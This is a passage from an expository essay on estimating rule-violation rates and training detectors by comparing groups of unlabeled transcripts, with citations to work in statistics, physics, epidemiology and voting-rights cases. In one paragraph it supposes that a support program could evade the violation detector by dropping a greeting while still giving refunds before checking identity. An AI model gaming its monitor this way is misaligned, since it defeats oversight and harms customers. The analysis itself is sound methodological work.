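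They correct the estimate using the share of the most suspicious items that are real violations. In team A, 37 of every 100 transcripts read like violations and 30 of those are violations, or 81%. Multiplying 37% by 81% gives the true 30%. The company might learn the 81% from a reviewer who is an expert only on this kind of case. If the reviewer's figure is too high, the corrected estimate is still no worse than the uncorrected one. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) proposes another remedy, copying some of the items that look most like violations into the sample of violations before estimating. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, however much data there is.

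Even when irreducibility holds, the estimate may be poor. According to *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021), every estimator can approach the right answer arbitrarily slowly in the worst case. This is plausible, because the estimate depends on transcripts that could belong to only one class, and these may be very rare.

### Using two independent features

In *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026) replace the irreducibility assumption with the assumption that two features are independent within a class. Suppose the second feature is that a refund chat is short, which is true of 50% of violations and 20% of compliant chats. If the features are independent within violations, a violation is equally likely to be short whether or not it contains the marker.

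In a mixture of the two classes, the features are no longer independent. A transcript with the marker is more likely to be a violation, and so more likely to be short. In team A, 21.5% of transcripts contain the marker and 29% are short. If the features were independent, 6.2% of transcripts would have both, but 9.7% do. The surplus disappears only when the company removes the right amount of team B from team A, leaving pure violations. The company can try different rates and check whether the features are independent in the recovered "violations".

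| Assumed rates of A and B | Contain the marker | Are short | Have both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% and 10% | 43.5% | 41% | 21.3% | 17.8% |
| 50% and 10% | 35.3% | 36.5% | 17.0% | 12.9% |

This exposes the mistaken 40%, which the transcripts alone could not. Other wrong pairs of rates, such as 23% and 1%, would still pass. Independence within violations fixes only the ratio between the two teams' compliant shares, which is 7/9 for both this pair and the true rates. Determining both rates requires a second equation, which comes from independence within the compliant class, possibly between a different pair of features. Both features in a pair must also differ between violations and compliant transcripts. The company still has to know which team breaks the rules more often, because the method separates the two classes without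 showing which one contains the violations.

Hirose and colleagues compared their estimator with three earlier ones that rely on irreducibility or a similar assumption. Each test used two groups of 2,000 items. One group contained only the class of interest, and the task was to estimate that class's share of the other group. The true share was 20%, 50% or 70%. The table gives the average error in percentage points on simulated data and three public datasets.

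| Estimator | Simulated | Shuttle | Wine | Dry Bean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEDPUL | 4.3 | 11.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| KM2 | 2.7 | 15.2 | 12.9 | 2.9 |
| EN | 6.3 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 10.7 |
| Independent features | 1.3 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The new estimator had the smallest error every time, though KM2 was close on Dry Bean. But the comparison was set up to favour the new estimator. Hirose and colleagues deliberately broke the older assumption, irreducibility, by moving 20% of one class into the other. They then made their own assumption, independence, hold by shuffling two halves of the features separately within each class. The results show how the estimators perform under these conditions, but not how often the conditions occur.

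They also looked for naturally independent features in data on breast cancer and dry beans. They found 2 to 88 suitable pairs, depending on the dataset and class, with average errors of 1.8 to 5.0 points. They used the true labels to find the pairs, which the refund company couldn't do, but the paper offers a test of independence that needs no labels.

Another experiment used simulated data from two mixed groups, as in the refund example, with violation rates of 50% and 20%. It made a weaker assumption, that two features are independent once the class and a third feature are known. The estimates were off by 7.7 and 5.6 percentage points on average with 100 items per group, and by 2.5 and 2.0 points with 1,000. In real refund chats, length and the marker would probably not be independent, because a longer chat has more chances to contain any given phrase. The company would need features that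 are less likely to be related, such as the wording of the offer and the time of day.

### Rough bounds and many groups

Estimating exact rates may be unnecessary if the company can give rough limits, for example that team A's rate is below 45% and at least 10 points above team B's. Hope and Shahaf's method, ballpark learning, uses such limits to train a classifier. It alternates between labeling the items to fit the current classifier as closely as the limits allow and retraining the classifier on those labels.

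The method reached 71% accuracy in the film-review test, where the true shares of favourable reviews in the three groups were about 60%, 45% and 25%. An ordinary classifier that treated the better groups as favourable and the worst as unfavourable reached 52%. With groups for "excellent", "nice" and "terrible", the method reached 73% and the classifier 55%.

The income results are less convincing. Hope and Shahaf grouped people in a census by education and predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. About 55% of people with a master's degree earned more than that, compared with 16% of those who stopped at high school. Accuracy was between 74% and 77%, depending on the features and groups, which is about the same as a classifier trained on 900 or 1,000 labelled people. But always guessing the lower income is right 75% of the time on this dataset.

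They also varied the limits in a test on newsgroup posts. Accuracy stayed roughly stable as they loosened the upper limit on the highest group's rate, but collapsed once that limit approached 100%. The refund transcripts don't provide such an upper limit, since they fit any rate for team A from 30% to 100%.

A learner can't tell from a ranking alone which trait the groups were ranked by. When Hope and Shahaf ranked Quebec above Texas, the method returned French words. They warned that the words from their religiosity ranking might reflect "sociological confounders" rather than religiosity. Any trait that increases from New York through Florida to Alabama fits that ranking equally well.

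When there are many groups, it may be enough to know which of two has the higher violation rate. Wu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision*, start by labelling everything in the group with the higher rate as positive and everything in the other as negative. They train a network on these labels for only a few rounds, because networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. They keep the items whose labels now look reliable, treat them as approximate samples of the two pure classes, and use them to estimate every group's rate. They then train a final classifier with the estimated rates. In an improved version, they use the first estimates to order all the groups, then repeat the procedure with several of the pairs whose rates differ most.

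Wu and colleagues tested this on four image collections, each divided into ten groups. In the improved version, the estimated rates were off by 2 to 5 points on average. The final classifiers came within about 0.3 points of their accuracy with the true rates, whereas random rates worked poorly. The method still assumes mutual irreducibility or a variant of it, although one estimator they tried weakens the assumption. The groups' rates were also spread evenly from 10% to 90%, so some groups were nearly pure. In the refund example, the starting labels would be wrong for 70% of team A's transcripts, and it is unclear whether the early rounds of training would still pick out the violations.

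### Where real rates come from

Companies and online communities often already have figures on rule-breaking, such as complaints, audit findings and bans, but these depend on enforcement as well as behaviour. Suppose a day team breaks the refund rule in 15% of chats and a night team in 20%. Supervisors are around during the day, so they catch 80% of the day team's violations but only 40% of the night team's. The recorded rates are therefore 12% for the day team and 8% for the night team. A company that relied on these rates would rank the teams in the wrong order, and its detector would flag the most compliant transcripts.

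Complaints also undercount violations of this rule, because few customers complain that a refund came too easily. Bans depend on how many moderators a community has and what they look for. If moderators watch one community closely because of its reputation, its members will be banned more often, and a learner that compares it with other communities will treat its members' ordinary way of writing as evidence of violations.

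A random audit avoids this bias if the same people read both teams' transcripts by the same standard. A small audit ranks the teams much more reliably than it measures their rates. With 50 transcripts from each team and true rates of 30% for A and 10% for B, the audit would rank A above B more than 99% of the time, but about one time in twelve it would put A's rate at 40% or more. Hope and Shahaf suggest using such samples to set cautious limits. For example, if nine of ten sampled items belong to a class, we might assume only that the class makes up more than half of the group.

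Biased records can still be useful if the violations that supervisors caught look like the ones they missed. The company can treat the caught transcripts as a sample of violations and estimate what share of all the day team's chats resemble them. If no compliant chat reads like a violation, the estimate is 15%, although the records show 12%. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar effect with underreported health conditions, such as smoking and intimate partner violence. People who don't report a condition can resemble those who do, so the estimate is higher than the share who report it. Zhu and colleagues treat this as an error because they want to estimate the reported share, but the company wants the true rate. However, supervisors probably notice blatant violations first, such as an agent promising a refund in the opening message, so the estimate would leave out many of the subtler ones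 and still be too low.

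## What is learned when the groups also differ in habits?

Two real support teams rarely write alike. If they differ in habits as well as violation rates, the difference between their transcripts has three parts, and only one comes from the rule.

### Three sources of difference

Give each team its own distributions, v_A and c_A for A's violations and compliant transcripts, and v_B and c_B for B's. The two mixtures are then

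p_A = θ_A v_A + (1 − θ_A) c_A

p_B = θ_B v_B + (1 − θ_B) c_B

A bar marks the average of the two teams, so θ̄ = (θ_A + θ_B)/2, and likewise for v̄ and c̄. The difference between two products equals the difference in one factor times the average of the other, plus the same with the factors swapped. For the violations, this gives

θ_A v_A − θ_B v_B = (θ_A − θ_B) v̄ + θ̄ (v_A − v_B)

and for the compliant transcripts

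(1 − θ_A) c_A − (1 − θ_B) c_B = −(θ_A − θ_B) c̄ + (1 − θ̄)(c_A − c_B)

Adding the two lines gives the full difference between the teams:

p_A − p_B = (θ_A − θ_B)(v̄ − c̄) + θ̄ (v_A − v_B) + (1 − θ̄)(c_A − c_B)

| Term | What it measures | Weight at rates of 30% and 10% | Weight at rates of 2% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| (θ_A − θ_B)(v̄ − c̄) | The rule: how violations differ from compliant items | 0.2 | 0.01 |
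| θ̄ (v_A − v_B) | Different ways of breaking the rule | 0.2 | 0.015 |
| (1 − θ̄)(c_A − c_B) | Different ways of behaving well | 0.8 | 0.985 |

If violations have the same distribution in both refund teams, and so do compliant transcripts, then v_A = v_B and c_A = c_B, and the difference between the teams reflects only the rule. Without that assumption, a difference between the teams' compliant transcripts counts four times as much as an equally large difference between violations and compliant transcripts.

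Demographers use the same algebra to compare death rates. One country may have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because people of the same age die more often. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) credits Evelyn Kitagawa with dividing the difference into these two parts in 1955. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) explains that some versions of her method keep a separate term for the interaction between the parts, while the averages used here divide it equally between them.

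The split can show that a difference doesn't have the cause people usually assume. *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (Sauerberg, 2026) applies it to gains in life expectancy between 1990 and 2019. Men in Spain gained more years than women, even though women's death rates fell at least as fast, because the same percentage fall adds more years to men's lives. People usually take a larger gain as a sign that death rates fell faster. Demographers can calculate each part of the difference because they know everybody's age, but the refund company doesn't know which transcripts are violations, so it sees only the total.

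The problem is worst when violations are rare. If team A breaks the rule in 2% of transcripts and team B in 1%, a marker that appears in every violation and nowhere else is one percentage point more common in team A. A habit that differs by one point among compliant transcripts adds 0.985 points to the difference between the teams, almost as much as the marker. Teams could easily differ by more than one point in a habit such as writing "thanks".

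The two features differ equally in frequency between the teams, but the perfect marker is more informative about a single transcript. It is twice as common in A, whereas a habit that rises from 50% to 51% hardly changes the odds that a transcript came from A. A classifier that outputs probabilities would still score the marked transcripts higher. If violations look the same in both teams, however, even a transcript that definitely contains a violation is only θ_A/θ_B times as likely to come from A as from B. This ratio, which is 2 here and 3 for the refund teams, limits how informative the marker can be, but it doesn't limit habits.

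### A greeting that outranks the marker

At violation rates of 30% and 10%, the "refund" marker appears in 21.5% of A's transcripts and 10.5% of B's, a ratio of 2.05. If "Hey there" opens 70% of A's chats and 30% of B's, its ratio is higher, at 2.33. Suppose the greeting is unrelated to refunds or identity checks within each team, so that it is equally common in violations and compliant chats. Then none of the 40-point difference comes from the rule. Since the average violation rate is 20%, the
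difference between the teams' violations contributes 0.2 × 40 = 8 points, and the difference between their compliant chats contributes the other 0.8 × 40 = 32.

The best group classifier uses both features. With equal numbers of transcripts from each team, it gives these results:

| Transcript contains | Share of A's | Share of B's | Probability given to team A | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
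| Greeting and marker | 15% | 3% | 83% | 79% |
| Greeting only | 55% | 27% | 67% | 12% |
| Marker only | 6% | 7% | 47% | 70% |
| Neither | 24% | 63% | 27% | 7% |

The middle two rows are in the wrong order. A friendly chat with no sign of a refund offer ranks above a formal one that is probably a violation. If the company uses the 59% cut-off that was right when the teams wrote alike, it flags every chat that opens with "Hey there" and no others. This catches 60% of violations, the same as using the marker alone, but it flags 48% of compliant chats, compared with 5% for the marker. Among the flagged chats, 24% are violations, compared with 20% of all chats. Within either team, flagging chats this way is no better than picking them at random.

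Deleting the greeting from the transcripts might not help. *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (2025) warns that neural networks can exploit subtle links between several features and the variable that defines the groups. Suppose the teams differ in ten unrelated habits, each found in 55% of A's chats and 45% of B's, so no single habit would look suspicious to somebody comparing the teams. A chat with eight of the ten is 3.3 times as likely to come from A as from B, which is a higher ratio than a definite violation alone can produce.

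### An experiment from particle physics

Physicists use group comparison to search for unknown particles. A heavy particle that decays into two jets would produce a small surplus of collisions in which the jets' combined mass is close to the particle's mass. Physicists compare collisions within a narrow range of masses to collisions just outside it. If ordinary collisions look alike in both groups, a classifier can tell the groups apart only by detecting collisions that produced the new particle.

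Das, Finke and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and robust methods for direct background estimation in resonant anomaly detection*, tested this on simulated collisions. They added 1,000 collisions involving a new particle, giving about six for every thousand ordinary ones in the chosen range. At two of three cut-offs, the classifier, using four features of the jets, strengthened the evidence for the particle from about two standard deviations to more than five, the usual threshold for a discovery.

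They then added one more feature, the angle between the jets, which varies with the combined mass even in ordinary collisions. The evidence no longer reached five standard deviations at any cut-off, because the classifier sorted collisions largely by angle. Das and colleagues call this a "complete failure". When they gave both groups ordinary collisions from the same range of masses, the classifier found the particle with or without the angle. So the failure came from the difference between the groups' ordinary collisions, not from the angle itself. This difference corresponds to c_A − c_B in the refund example.

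They also measured this difference directly, using data that contained no new particles. With the angle included, about twice as many collisions passed the cut as expected if the groups were alike. Without the angle, the excess was about 20% or less. They corrected for the excess, so they never announced a particle that wasn't there. The refund company can make the same correction only if it has transcripts it knows are compliant.

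Benne, Hein and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Adaptation against Background Sculpting in Anomaly Detection at the LHC*, repeated the test with neural networks instead of decision trees. The networks lost essentially all ability to find the particle when they were given the angle, and discouraging them from using information about mass restored only part of that ability. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020) had already explained that this failure happens when the groups differ more from each other than the new particle's collisions differ from ordinary ones. This is more likely when violations are rare.

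### Why more transcripts don't settle it

Suppose a newcomer knows only that team A breaks some rule more often than team B, and notices that "Hey there" opens 70% of A's chats and 30% of B's. The company might forbid the greeting, or the greeting might be a harmless habit and the company might forbid early refunds, which A gives in 30% of chats and B in 10%. Team A breaks the rule more often in both cases, and the transcripts are the same. More transcripts would measure these rates more precisely, but they wouldn't help the newcomer tell which explanation is right.

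The same holds for any two groups and any set of features, not just the refund transcripts. Rates of 100% and 0% fit any data, because everything in A then counts as a violation and everything in B as compliant. Nobody would believe those rates, but less extreme ones often fit too. So if the rates are unknown, transcripts from two groups can't show that the assumption is false, and any difference between the groups could reflect either a rule or a habit.

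Knowing the violation rates helps detect large differences in habit. The rule alone can't create a difference larger than the gap between those rates, which is 20 points for the refund teams. Their use of "Hey there" differs by 40 points, and the formula for recovering violations gives 4.5 × 70% − 3.5 × 30% = 210% of violations opening with it, which is impossible. But if the greeting opened 40% of A's chats and 30% of B's, the formulas would give 75% for violations and 25% for compliant chats. These figures are believable, and they would make the greeting look like a better marker of violations than many real ones. Catching errors of this size takes other evidence, such as a few labelled transcripts or a third team.

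*Unsupervised Learning under Latent Label Shift* (Roberts, Mani and colleagues, 2022) sums up the idea behind group comparison as "elements that shift together group together". If butterflies and caterpillars are both common in some places and both scarce in others, a learner can guess that they belong to one species, although they look nothing alike. The paper's proof assumes that only the hidden classes change from place to place. Early refunds and "Hey there" are both rarer in team B than in team A, so with only these two teams to compare, a learner following this principle would put them in the same class.

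Kumagai and colleagues make a related point about classifiers trained on one dataset and used on another. They say it is generally difficult or impossible to tell from unlabelled data what kind of change has occurred. Their method avoids guessing by using extra groups from the new setting, but it still requires the groups within each setting to share their class-conditionals.

### The same problem in a court case

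Social scientists have argued about this for decades under the name *ecological inference*, which means working out how individuals behave from totals for the places where they live. *Ecological regression and voting rights* (Freedman, Klein and colleagues, 1990) describes a lawsuit over the electoral districts of Los Angeles County. The plaintiffs had to show that Hispanic voters supported Hispanic candidates and that other voters did not. Because the ballot is secret, their experts had only each precinct's vote totals and the share of its registered voters who were Hispanic.

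The experts assumed that neither Hispanic voters nor other voters behaved differently from precinct to precinct, except by chance. This is the shared class-conditionals assumption, with ethnicity in place of violation and compliance. Freedman and colleagues, consultants for the county's lawyers, proposed the opposite, that people in the same precinct vote alike whatever their ethnicity, and fitted the same line to the same data.

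In a precinct with 50 Hispanic and 450 other registered voters, both models predict 42.5 votes for Feliciano, a Hispanic candidate for sheriff. Under the plaintiffs' assumption, 18.4% of the Hispanic voters and 7.4% of the others chose him, while under the alternative, 8.5% of each group did. The court needed to know which was right but couldn't tell from the vote totals. The company is worse off than the court in one way, since the experts knew the mix of voters in each of about 6,500 precincts.

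Freedman and colleagues also tried both models on party registration, for which they had the true figures.

| | Hispanic voters registered as Democrats | Other voters registered as Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour in every precinct | 80.5% | 50.1% |
| Neighbours behave alike | 61.0% | 54.5% |
| True figures | 66.8% | 53.5% |

The plaintiffs' assumption led to an estimate more than twice the true gap between the two groups, while the alternative led to an estimate of half the true gap. The plaintiffs' assumption failed because Hispanic voters differed from place to place. About 54% of them were Democrats in precincts with few Hispanic voters, compared with 90% in heavily Hispanic ones. When Freedman and colleagues applied the same assumption to a state assembly election, they got an estimate that 231% of Hispanic voters supported one candidate, which is as impossible as the 210%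 for the greeting.

Both kinds of difference are often present. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, checked about a million people's Covid-19 vaccination records. Republicans were less likely to be vaccinated than Democrats in the same county, and people of either party were less likely to be vaccinated in more Republican counties. Elzayn and colleagues show that each of the two classic estimators is unbiased only if one of these effects is zero. They instead assume that both effects have the same direction and report a range. From county totals, they estimate that 61% to 81% of Democrats and 33% to 56% of Republicans were vaccinated.

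The refund company could use a similar argument if it knew that habits and violations shifted a feature in the same direction. The observed difference would then be an upper limit on the part due to the rule. The company might know the directions for some features, but it is unlikely to know them for every phrase in a transcript.

Researchers disagree about how far better statistics can help. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* argues that regression can achieve much more than the literature suggests, and says that researchers ignore many plausible influences on the behaviour they study. According to *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026), more than twenty sets of authors have proposed methods since 1997, and all such methods fail when their central condition does not hold. It compares this condition to the assumption in causal research that the researcher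 has measured every relevant difference between groups. Extra variables may well help when there are thousands of precincts, but two teams provide only two points, and a line fits them perfectly whatever caused the difference.

### How the assumption fails in practice

**Different violations.** Suppose team A's agents offer early cash refunds but never promise early vouchers, while half of team B's violations are early voucher promises. These promises then appear in 5% of B's chats and none of A's. The group classifier treats them as a sign of team B, so the company would count a clear violation as evidence of compliance. Groups from different periods can differ in the same way. Kumagai and colleagues give the example of computer security, where new types of attack keep appearing.

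**Better hiding.** Suppose A's agents have learned that supervisors search for the word "refund", and now use it in only 10% of their violations, while B's agents still use it in 60%. Both teams use it in 5% of compliant chats. The word appears in 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 5% = 6.5% of A's chats and 10.5% of B's. It is still more common in violations than in compliant chats within each team, but it is now more common overall in the team that breaks the rule less. Comparing the teams would therefore make chats without the word look the most suspicious. This matters most when the group that breaks the rule more also has the most reason to hide it.

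**More opportunities.** Suppose 60% of A's customers ask for a refund and 20% of B's do, and agents on both teams skip the identity check in half of these chats. The violation rates are again 30% and 10%, although the agents are equally careless. Properly handled refunds also make up 30% of A's chats and 10% of B's, so violations and proper refunds are both three times as common in A's chats as in B's. The best group classifier therefore gives them the same score, because it has learned to recognise refund requests. More transcripts or a more powerful network wouldn't help it tell them apart. The company could stop the classifier from relying on refund requests by comparing only chats that contain one, but then both teams would have a violation rate of 50% and there would be no rate gap to learn from.

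**Different topics or dialects.** If A serves customers in Glasgow and B serves customers in London, place names and regional words will distinguish the teams even though they are unrelated to refunds. These differences affect nearly every transcript, including the compliant ones, so they have the largest weight in what is learned. They matter especially when the groups are whole online communities, whose members often share a subject and a way of speaking.

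A difference in habits can also hide a real marker of violations. If B's manager tells agents to explain the refund policy to every fifth customer, the marker might appear in 20% of B's compliant chats. It would appear in 24% of B's chats overall, compared with 21.5% of A's. A company that looked only for features more common in A would discard a marker that appears in 60% of violations.

### Predicting violations and learning what is forbidden

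A habit linked to rule-breaking can be useful evidence, whatever caused the link. In the two teams' pooled chats, 24% of those with "Hey there" are violations, compared with 16% of those without it. If a reviewer has time to read only a few chats and doesn't know which team they came from, it makes sense to start with those that contain the greeting.

This evidence is weak, though, and the reviewer can only use it to infer which team probably wrote the chat. Once the reviewer knows the team, the greeting adds nothing, because A's chats are violations 30% of the time with or without it, and B's 10%. The company already knew that A was worse, so it learns nothing new from a classifier that relies on the greeting. The prediction would also fail for a third team that writes "Hey there" but always checks identity.

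Some habits predict violations within each team. Agents in a hurry might skip the identity check and also make more typing errors. If this is equally true of both teams, it doesn't violate the assumption of shared class-conditionals, and the best detector should use the errors. A detector trained on individually labelled transcripts would use them too. So even when the assumption holds, group comparison can pick up behavior that accompanies violations but that the company allows, such as typing errors.

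To find out what is forbidden, we have to ask whether a chat would still break the rule if the agent changed one thing and left the rest alone. Moving the identity check ahead of the refund offer makes a violating chat compliant, while replacing "Hey there" with "Good afternoon" or correcting the spelling doesn't. Two sets of transcripts show which features occur together, but not what such a change would do.

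Whether this matters depends on how the company uses the scores. A reviewer who reads every flagged chat before acting will waste time on false alarms, but can avoid blaming anyone for a greeting. If the company instead penalises agents automatically, 70% of A's compliant chats count against the agents who wrote them. The problem is worse if a support program learns to avoid high scores. By dropping "Hey there", the program could lower the score of a chat with an early refund from 83% to 47%, well below the cut-off, and still give the refund before checking who the customer is.

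## Can one check that violations look the same in every group?

Unlabelled transcripts can sometimes show that violations differ between groups, but they can't show that violations look the same in every group, because some habits look exactly like a rule in the transcripts. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) similarly concludes that, when adapting a classifier to new data, nobody can verify assumptions about how the two datasets are related without labels from both. But the checks that need no labels take little effort, and they catch the largest habits.

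### Impossible percentages

If the company knows both violation rates, it can check whether the formula that recovers violations returns a share between 0% and 100%. For the greeting that opened 70% of A's chats and 30% of B's, the formula returned 210%, so the check failed. A failure means that either the rates are wrong or the teams differ in more than how often they break the rule. But a greeting that has nothing to do with the rule in either team can still pass. If it opens 40% of A's chats and 35% of B's, the formulas return 57.5% for violations and 32.5% for compliant chats. With the greeting at 35% in team B, any share from about 27% to 49% in team A would pass.

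The check is stronger when the company applies it to combinations of features. Take the earlier ten habits, each found in 55% of A's chats and 45% of B's. For any one habit, the formula gives believable figures of 90% for violations and 40% for compliant chats. But at least six of the ten appear in 50.4% of A's chats and 26.2% of B's, and for that combination the formula gives an impossible 135% for violations. To avoid guessing which combination to try, the company can train a group classifier, measure the share of each team's transcripts it flags among those it wasn't trained on, and put those shares into the formula.

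A small gap between the groups' violation rates makes the check stricter. If the teams broke the rule in 2% and 1% of chats, and the greeting appeared in 40% and 35% of them, the formula would give 530%. But a small gap also magnifies chance variation just as much. With 1,000 transcripts per team, the typical error is about 213 percentage points, so the result would barely count as evidence against the assumption.

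Epidemiologists run the same calculation in reverse, using a diagnostic test's accuracy and the share of positive results to estimate how many people or animals are infected. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, point out that the estimate can be negative or above 100%, in which case the assumed accuracy must be wrong for that population. Suppose the "refund" marker appears in only 3% of a new team's chats. If it appeared in 60% of the team's violations and 5% of its compliant chats, as it does in A and B, the team's violation rate would be (3% − 5%) / 55%, or about −4%. If the marker appeared in 16% of the team's chats, the estimate would be 20%, which is plausible but doesn't show that the marker works the same way there.

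### Three groups on a line

If violations and compliant chats look the same everywhere, then for any feature

share in a team = share among compliant chats + violation rate × (share among violations − share among compliant chats)

This is a straight line in the violation rate. Suppose a third team, C, breaks the rule in 20% of its chats, halfway between B and A. Every feature's share in C must also be halfway between its shares in B and A. Equivalently, the company should recover the same violations whichever two teams it compares.

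| Feature | A (30%) | C (20%) | B (10%) | Share among violations, from A and C | Share among violations, from C and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Refund" marker | 21.5% | 16% | 10.5% | 60% | 60% |
| Greeting, uneven steps | 40% | 36% | 35% | 68% | 44% |
| Greeting, even steps | 40% | 37.5% | 35% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Customer asks for a refund | 60% | 40% | 20% | 200% | 200% |

The uneven greeting passed the two-team check but fails this one. It is only 1.5 points off the line, so the company would need about 12,000 transcripts per team for an 80% chance of detecting the deviation, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

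The greeting whose use rises in even steps passes the test. This could easily happen if the habit and the violations have the same cause. For example, managers who push for speed might encourage informal greetings and also tolerate skipped identity checks. Adding more teams makes it less likely that an unrelated habit fits the line by accident, but it doesn't help if the habit keeps rising in proportion to the violation rate.

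The last row is the earlier case in which agents on every team skip the check for half of the customers who ask for a refund. Refund requests fit the line perfectly, and the company can tell only from the impossible 200% that they are not the violation. If it knew only the order of the teams, it could assume violation rates of 60%, 40% and 20%, and conclude that the rule forbids customers from asking for refunds.

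The line test can also work without known rates. The marker puts C halfway between B and A, while the uneven greeting puts it only a fifth of the way, so they can't both be right. But without the rates, the company can't tell which is the habit. A second rule would also break the line, because it adds a third class.

Jochmans, Henry and Salanié (2021), in *Inference on two-component mixtures under tail restrictions*, give a formal econometric version of the test for populations that mix the same two components in different proportions. Two populations are just enough to recover the components, and a third makes the model testable. The test recovers a component from two different pairings of the populations and checks whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. It doesn't need known proportions, because they assume that extremely high values come almost entirely from one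 component and extremely low values from the other. A rejection may mean that this assumption failed, not that the components differ between populations. Jochmans and colleagues prove that the test detects one such failure given enough data, and leave a detailed study of its power to future work.

### Elements that shift together

Other researchers take the line for granted and use it to discover the classes. Roberts and colleagues do this in a setting called latent label shift, on the principle that elements that shift together belong together. Their method trains a network to predict which group an item came from, clusters the items by the network's output, and works out what mixture of classes in each group would produce those clusters. It needs at least as many groups as classes, and the number of classes must be known.

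A test of the new method used photographs of two species of butterflies and moths, as adults and as caterpillars. An ordinary clustering method, which groups photographs that look alike, assigned 59% to the right species, not much better than guessing. With two groups that contained very different proportions of the species, the new method got 95% right. With more similar groups, it got 68% right, compared with 60% for ordinary clustering.

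Roberts and colleagues drew all the groups from a single collection, so each species had about the same balance of adults and caterpillars in every group. That balance might vary in photographs from real places. If one place were photographed in spring and another in late summer, caterpillars of both species could be rarer in one place than in the other, and the method might separate the life stages instead of the species. The evenly rising greeting would still be classed with the violations, even with three support teams to compare.

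### Two imperfect tests for one disease

Veterinary researchers often have two tests for an infection and no perfect test to judge them by. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the accuracy of both tests by using them on every animal in two populations with different infection rates. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of infected animals that test positive, and its *specificity* is the share of uninfected animals that test negative. Their method assumes that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, and that the tests err independently among infected animals and among uninfected ones.

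An animal can test positive on both tests, on only the first, on only the second, or on neither. These four shares add up to 100%, so each population provides three independent quantities, and two populations provide six. The model also has six unknowns: an infection rate for each population, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each test. The data are therefore just enough to estimate the unknowns, and can't also be used to check whether each test is equally accurate in both populations.

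The refund company could treat the marker and the shortness of a chat as two tests for a violation. Suppose A's agents have learned to avoid the word "refund", so the marker appears in 45% of their violations but 60% of B's. Everything else is the same in both teams. The Hui–Walter equations then give these answers:

| | True in team A | True in team B | Hui–Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 30% | 10% | 35% for A, 16% for B |
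| Violations with the marker | 45% | 60% | 40% |
| Compliant chats with the marker | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Violations that are short | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Compliant chats that are short | 20% | 20% | 18% |

The estimates are all possible values, and they reproduce the observed shares exactly. Yet the 40% estimate is lower than the true figure in both teams. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis*, which concerns a bacterium that infects cattle, cites limited simulations of what happens when a test's accuracy differs between populations. In those simulations, the estimate moved towards the test's sensitivity in the more infected population. Here the estimate moves past the corresponding figure, the one for the team with more violations.

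A third population adds three observed quantities but only one unknown, its infection rate. There are then nine quantities and seven unknowns, which leaves two quantities for testing the model. Suppose team C breaks the rule in 20% of chats and uses the marker in 52.5% of its violations. The share of short chats puts C halfway between the other teams, so under the model the marker should appear in 13.75% of its chats, but it appears in 14.5%. With this comparison alone, the company would need roughly 25,000 transcripts per team to detect the difference reliably.

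Rydevik, Innocent and McKendrick (2018), in *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, faced this problem while planning a trial for bovine tuberculosis. A cattle vaccine can interfere with tests for the disease, so a new test might be less accurate in vaccinated animals. Simply comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated animals would require the researchers to assume that the test is equally accurate in both groups. They warn that if this were wrong, the shared estimates would be biased in opposite directions in the two groups. The assumption would appear to give 40,000 samples the precision of 80,000, but the gain would be spurious.

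One proposal is to find two populations with different infection rates and divide each into vaccinated and unvaccinated animals. The four groups provide twelve observed quantities, enough to estimate test accuracy separately by vaccination status. But the test is only worth using if its specificity is at least 99.85%, and in simulations with a true specificity of 99.9%, even 50,000 samples were not enough to establish with 95% certainty that the test met this threshold.

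Other researchers have relied more on biological arguments. Bronsvoort, von Wissmann and colleagues (2010), in *No Gold Standard Estimation of the Sensitivity and Specificity*, used two DNA tests for a parasite on cattle, pigs, sheep and goats in western Kenya, treating each species as a population. They argued that the amount of parasite in the blood was similar enough across species for the tests to work equally well. They worried that a related parasite in cattle might cause false alarms, so they repeated the analysis without the cattle and got similar results. But only 28 of the remaining animals had tested positive on either test, too few to reveal a moderate difference in sensitivity.

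*Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, a study of the bacterium *Brucella* in Tanzanian livestock, says the assumption that tests are equally accurate in every group is "difficult to meet". It considers the assumption met because the species, timing and procedures were similar across groups, but it acknowledges that other infections might trigger the tests more often in some places.

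The other assumption, independent errors, also matters a lot. In an example with three tests, Lewis and Torgerson estimated that 36% of subjects were infected when they allowed two of the tests to err together, and 18% when they didn't. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* confirmed in simulations that wrongly assuming independence biases the results, though this was still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect.

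### Are the violations that were caught typical?

Suppose the day team's supervisors have caught some violations, and all its other chats are unlabeled. Learning from such data is called positive-unlabeled learning. For violations to look the same in both groups, the caught ones must be a random sample of all violations. Researchers call this assumption *selected completely at random* (SCAR).

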